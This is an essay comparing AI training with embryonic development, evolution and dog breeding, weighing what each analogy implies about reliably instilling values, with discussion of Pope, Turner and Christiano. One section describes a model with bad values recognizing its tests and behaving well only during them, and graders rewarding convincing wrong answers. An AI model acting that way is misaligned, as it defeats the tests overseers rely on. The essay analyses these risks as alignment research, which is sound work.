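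Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce error. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman compares this with evolution, and compares a model's ability to learn from its prompt with human learning. On this view, AI training looks unlike human learning only because people have compared the wrong processes. Byrnes explains in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that evolution and training both involve one algorithm editing another. Gradient descent edits the algorithm that plays Pac-Man in a system learning the game, much as natural selection edited the algorithm that ran our ancestors' brains.

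Whether training is more like development or evolution matters because development is much more repeatable. Elephant embryos that survive to birth nearly always become normal elephants, but if evolution started again from the first animals, we couldn't count on elephants evolving again. If training is like development, embryos give some reason to hope that separate training runs will produce models with similar values. If it is like evolution, embryos suggest at most that a single trained model may behave consistently across conversations.

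Training is in one respect more like development than like natural selection, because it directly changes what a network knows, whereas natural selection changes only the genes that help to build a brain. But the similarity is limited, since a horse embryo that grows in a donkey's womb still becomes a horse, while the same code trained on different text produces a different model. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, expects a model's values to depend much more on its data than on its architecture. The data therefore play part of the role of both the genome and the womb.

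### Pope's case against evolutionary analogies

The "sharp left turn" is a forecast that AI systems' abilities will suddenly become far more general, while the methods that had kept their values acceptable stop working. Its supporters often cite human history. People went from stone tools to spacecraft in a short time by evolutionary standards, and many now use contraception, although natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants.

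Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to culture, which removed a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while the genome goes through a single round of selection. Before culture, nearly everything an individual had learned was lost at death. If culture preserves even a ten-thousandth of each generation's learning, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. Developers don't train a model for a billion steps, delete it and keep only a slight change to its design, so they have no comparable loss of learning to prevent.

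Pope also denies that contraception shows a trained system going wrong in new conditions. People alive today learned their values in the modern environment, rather than learning them in the ancestral one and then moving, so they are more like a separate training run on different data.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that this is less reassuring than Pope thinks. If values depend so heavily on the details of training, and developers keep changing those details as they build more capable systems, the values could keep changing too. The reply adds that if people had turned out to care mainly about spreading their genes, everyone would have counted that as good news about AI, so the fact that they don't must be at least slightly bad news. The logic is sound, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one species and a process that differs from training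 in important ways.

Under Pope's standard, evolution's failures are evidence about AI only if training shares their cause. The same standard must also apply to the success of embryos. That success depends on feedback, matched parameters, the early death of faulty embryos and a long history of selection, so its relevance to AI depends on whether training has anything with the same effects.

### Where embryos have the advantage

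Natural selection has acted on vast numbers of animal embryos over more than half a billion years, while developers train only a few frontier models. With so few attempts, even a perfect record is weak evidence of reliability. If five runs in a row turn out well, the true failure rate could still be 45%, since at that rate about one series of five in twenty would contain no failures. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 successes in a row. All copies of a released model also share its faults, whereas the death of one embryo leaves others unharmed. But evolution needed so many attempts partly because it has no foresight, while developers can plan and practise on small models first.

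Faulty embryos often die early because the fault itself stops them from growing, so no separate check is needed to remove them. But bad values need not stop a model from running, so a model that has them is likely to be released unless the tests are good enough to expose them.

An embryo also doesn't know what would end its development, while a capable AI system may understand its tests. Suppose a model with good values passes a certain kind of test 99% of the time, and one with bad values passes half the time. If the results are independent, ten passes in a row reduce the odds that a model has bad values more than 900-fold. But if the bad model recognizes the tests and behaves well during them, it also passes 99% of the time, and no number of passes would change the odds. Developers would need tests that the system can't distinguish from real use, or a way to read its intentions from its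 internal activity. This difference is probably the most serious, because it grows as systems become more capable.

Natural selection mostly acts on whether a body works. A heart that only looks healthy won't keep an embryo alive, but a convincing wrong answer can earn a model the same reward as a right one. Selection can also act on appearance when an animal's success depends on what other animals perceive. Tigers look orange to humans, but deer have trouble telling orange from green, so hunting deer put little selection pressure on tigers to evolve greener coats. A grader's blind spots could likewise leave parts of a model's values unconstrained. The problem is smaller where the grader can check the result directly, as with a mathematical proof, and larger for traits such as honesty.

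Finally, an embryo has little power over the womb, which keeps conditions within a range that development can tolerate. An AI system can change its conditions by writing software, persuading people or producing text that later models learn from. These changes might take it outside the range in which its values were stable, much as raising children indoors took eyesight outside the conditions in which it developed well. Pope considers the risks manageable, but worries more about AI systems that keep refining their own training data than about ones that improve designs, because the feedback could move their values away from human-compatible ones.

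Biologists also know what a normal embryo of a species looks like, but people disagree about which values an AI system should have. In *Short thoughts on AI alignment*, Levin considers human values too varied to serve as a single target and notes that some cultures reject even individual agency and free thinking. Some people would therefore object even to a training process that always produced the values its developers chose, though their disagreement doesn't make training less reliable.

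### Where developers have the advantage

Natural selection only weakly favours buffers against rare disturbances. Developers can include a rare emergency in training as often as they like, much as researchers trained automata to regenerate by repeatedly damaging them, but someone first has to think of the emergency or find it with an automated search.

Developers can also save a model, disturb one copy, see whether it recovers and return to the original. Biologists can damage fly or frog embryos, but they cannot restore an embryo to an earlier state and try something else. Researchers can record all of a model's internal activity, although they understand only part of it. Pope expects methods that depend on a model's internal structure to be the most likely to stop working when designs change.

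When training reveals an error, gradient descent can adjust all the relevant parameters at once, while natural selection can only act once a useful mutation has arisen. Developers who notice a problem can also stop a run and change the data, but evolution cannot correct an animal that learns the wrong thing during its life.

Christiano argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection because developers choose what to reward. He expects that if people had bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, they would have succeeded across the current range of human behaviour. If friendly and very capable people ran the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly fail only far beyond current human abilities.

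Dogs support this up to a point. They have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of stress hormone than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprompted. But breeders who wanted flat-faced pugs and bulldogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe. Breeders also started with wolves, which already lived in groups and cared for their young, while a network starts with random parameters. Unlike a dog, a network might also understand the process that is shaping it.

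Pretraining on human writing partly makes up for the random start. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that because models have to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, these concepts are more likely, though not guaranteed, to shape their motives. According to *The Selfish Machine*, some people are also optimistic because AI systems did not evolve through the ruthless competition that made animals selfish. However, these systems do learn from text written by and about selfish people.

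Pope lists eight safety methods for shaping or checking models' behaviour and eleven technical advances, and suggests testing random pairs to see whether the advance weakens the method. He expects some interference, but only of a kind that ordinary engineering can fix. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that all of these methods have worked on systems of similar ability, while the fear is that they will fail on much more capable ones. Repeating the tests as models improve would show whether interference is growing, but could still miss a sudden failure.

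### If the genome cannot specify values

The comparison so far has been with how bodies develop, not how people acquire values. Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot directly specify most values. People learn the concept of death, and nobody could predict which of a newborn's neurons will come to represent it. The genome therefore can't contain instructions for a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. The same applies to thoughts about family, status or cheating.

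The senses are different, because signals from the eye arrive at predictable places. Genes could build a simple detector for cute faces there and connect it to a reward. Turner concludes that the genome supplies a learning system and fairly simple rewards, and that most values form through experience.

Turner doubts that concepts reliably form in the same places relative to one another, because the brains of people born blind are organized very differently. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people store the concept of a person would miss it in blind people, yet they care about others too. He first put the chance that the genome has direct access to such concepts below 4%, raised it to about 8% after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3%.

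One reply to Turner is that evolution had already built systems for regulating hunger, fear and mating before it produced large learning brains. A brain that learns to predict signals from the body will link its idea of an armed attacker to the fear such a person arouses, so the genome can influence the idea without locating it. Turner agreed that the essay should have discussed this mechanism, but asked for evidence that it works for abstract concepts.

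Another reply uses imprinting as an example. A newly hatched chick has a crude detector for large moving things nearby, which are nearly always its parents, and what it learns about them gradually replaces the detector. In unusual surroundings, it may imprint on a person or a glider instead. Turner accepts that genes can guide learning this way, but notes that a chick can see its parents, so the example doesn't show that genes can find an abstract concept. The two sides largely agree that genes shape values indirectly, but disagree about how far that influence extends.

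*The heritability of human values* criticizes Turner and Pope's theory of values from the standpoint of behaviour genetics. But evidence of heritability concerns differences between people, not how any one person's values form. Genes that make someone more sensitive to pain, or fonder of company, could produce heritable differences in values without specifying any value. A comment on *The heritability of human values* suggests that the innate reward system might take thousands of lines of simplified code to describe, but everything an adult likes and wants might take millions or billions.

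If Turner is roughly right, training a model is more like how a brain acquires values than how an embryo builds a heart. Pope also considers human learning more informative than evolution. But learning produces less uniform results than embryonic development does, even in something as basic as vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. A comment on Turner's essay cites a 1960s study of 16 societies, in which American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while the illusion had no detectable effect on San foragers of the Kalahari. Values vary at least as much, since people with the same body plan hold very different views about religion, politics and the treatment of animals.

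Nearly everyone comes to care about somebody, though, and developers have more control over a model's rewards than parents have over a child's. Human brains sometimes make cruelty or lying feel good, but developers can try to avoid rewarding either in a model. It is harder to judge how human values would hold up if people had much more power. People mostly deal with others of roughly similar power. Many treat children and pets kindly, but few have ever been able to take whatever they wanted without opposition.

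### A claim that could be wrong

A defensible version of the analogy is that training can reliably produce complex values, within a stated range of conditions, if the process corrects errors in those values or discards models that have them. This doesn't imply that current methods do so, or that the resulting values would be good.

To test the claim, developers could train 20 models on the same data from different random starting parameters, and check that all of them pass the same tests of their values. They could then give every model the same small amount of unrelated training and put it in situations within the stated range that the tests had not covered. If the process canalizes values, the models should still make much the same choices. Divergent choices would refute the claim for that process. Frontier models cost too much to train 20 times, so developers would have to start with smaller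 ones, whose values may be too simple to give a conclusive result.

Researchers could also vary the complexity of the values. Suppose each principle in a model's constitution fails to take hold in 2% of training runs, independently of the others. Then all the principles would take hold in about 90% of runs if there were 5 of them, 67% if there were 20, and only 20% if there were 80. If real training runs showed a similar decline, the small-target argument would hold for training, even though embryos build bodies reliably.
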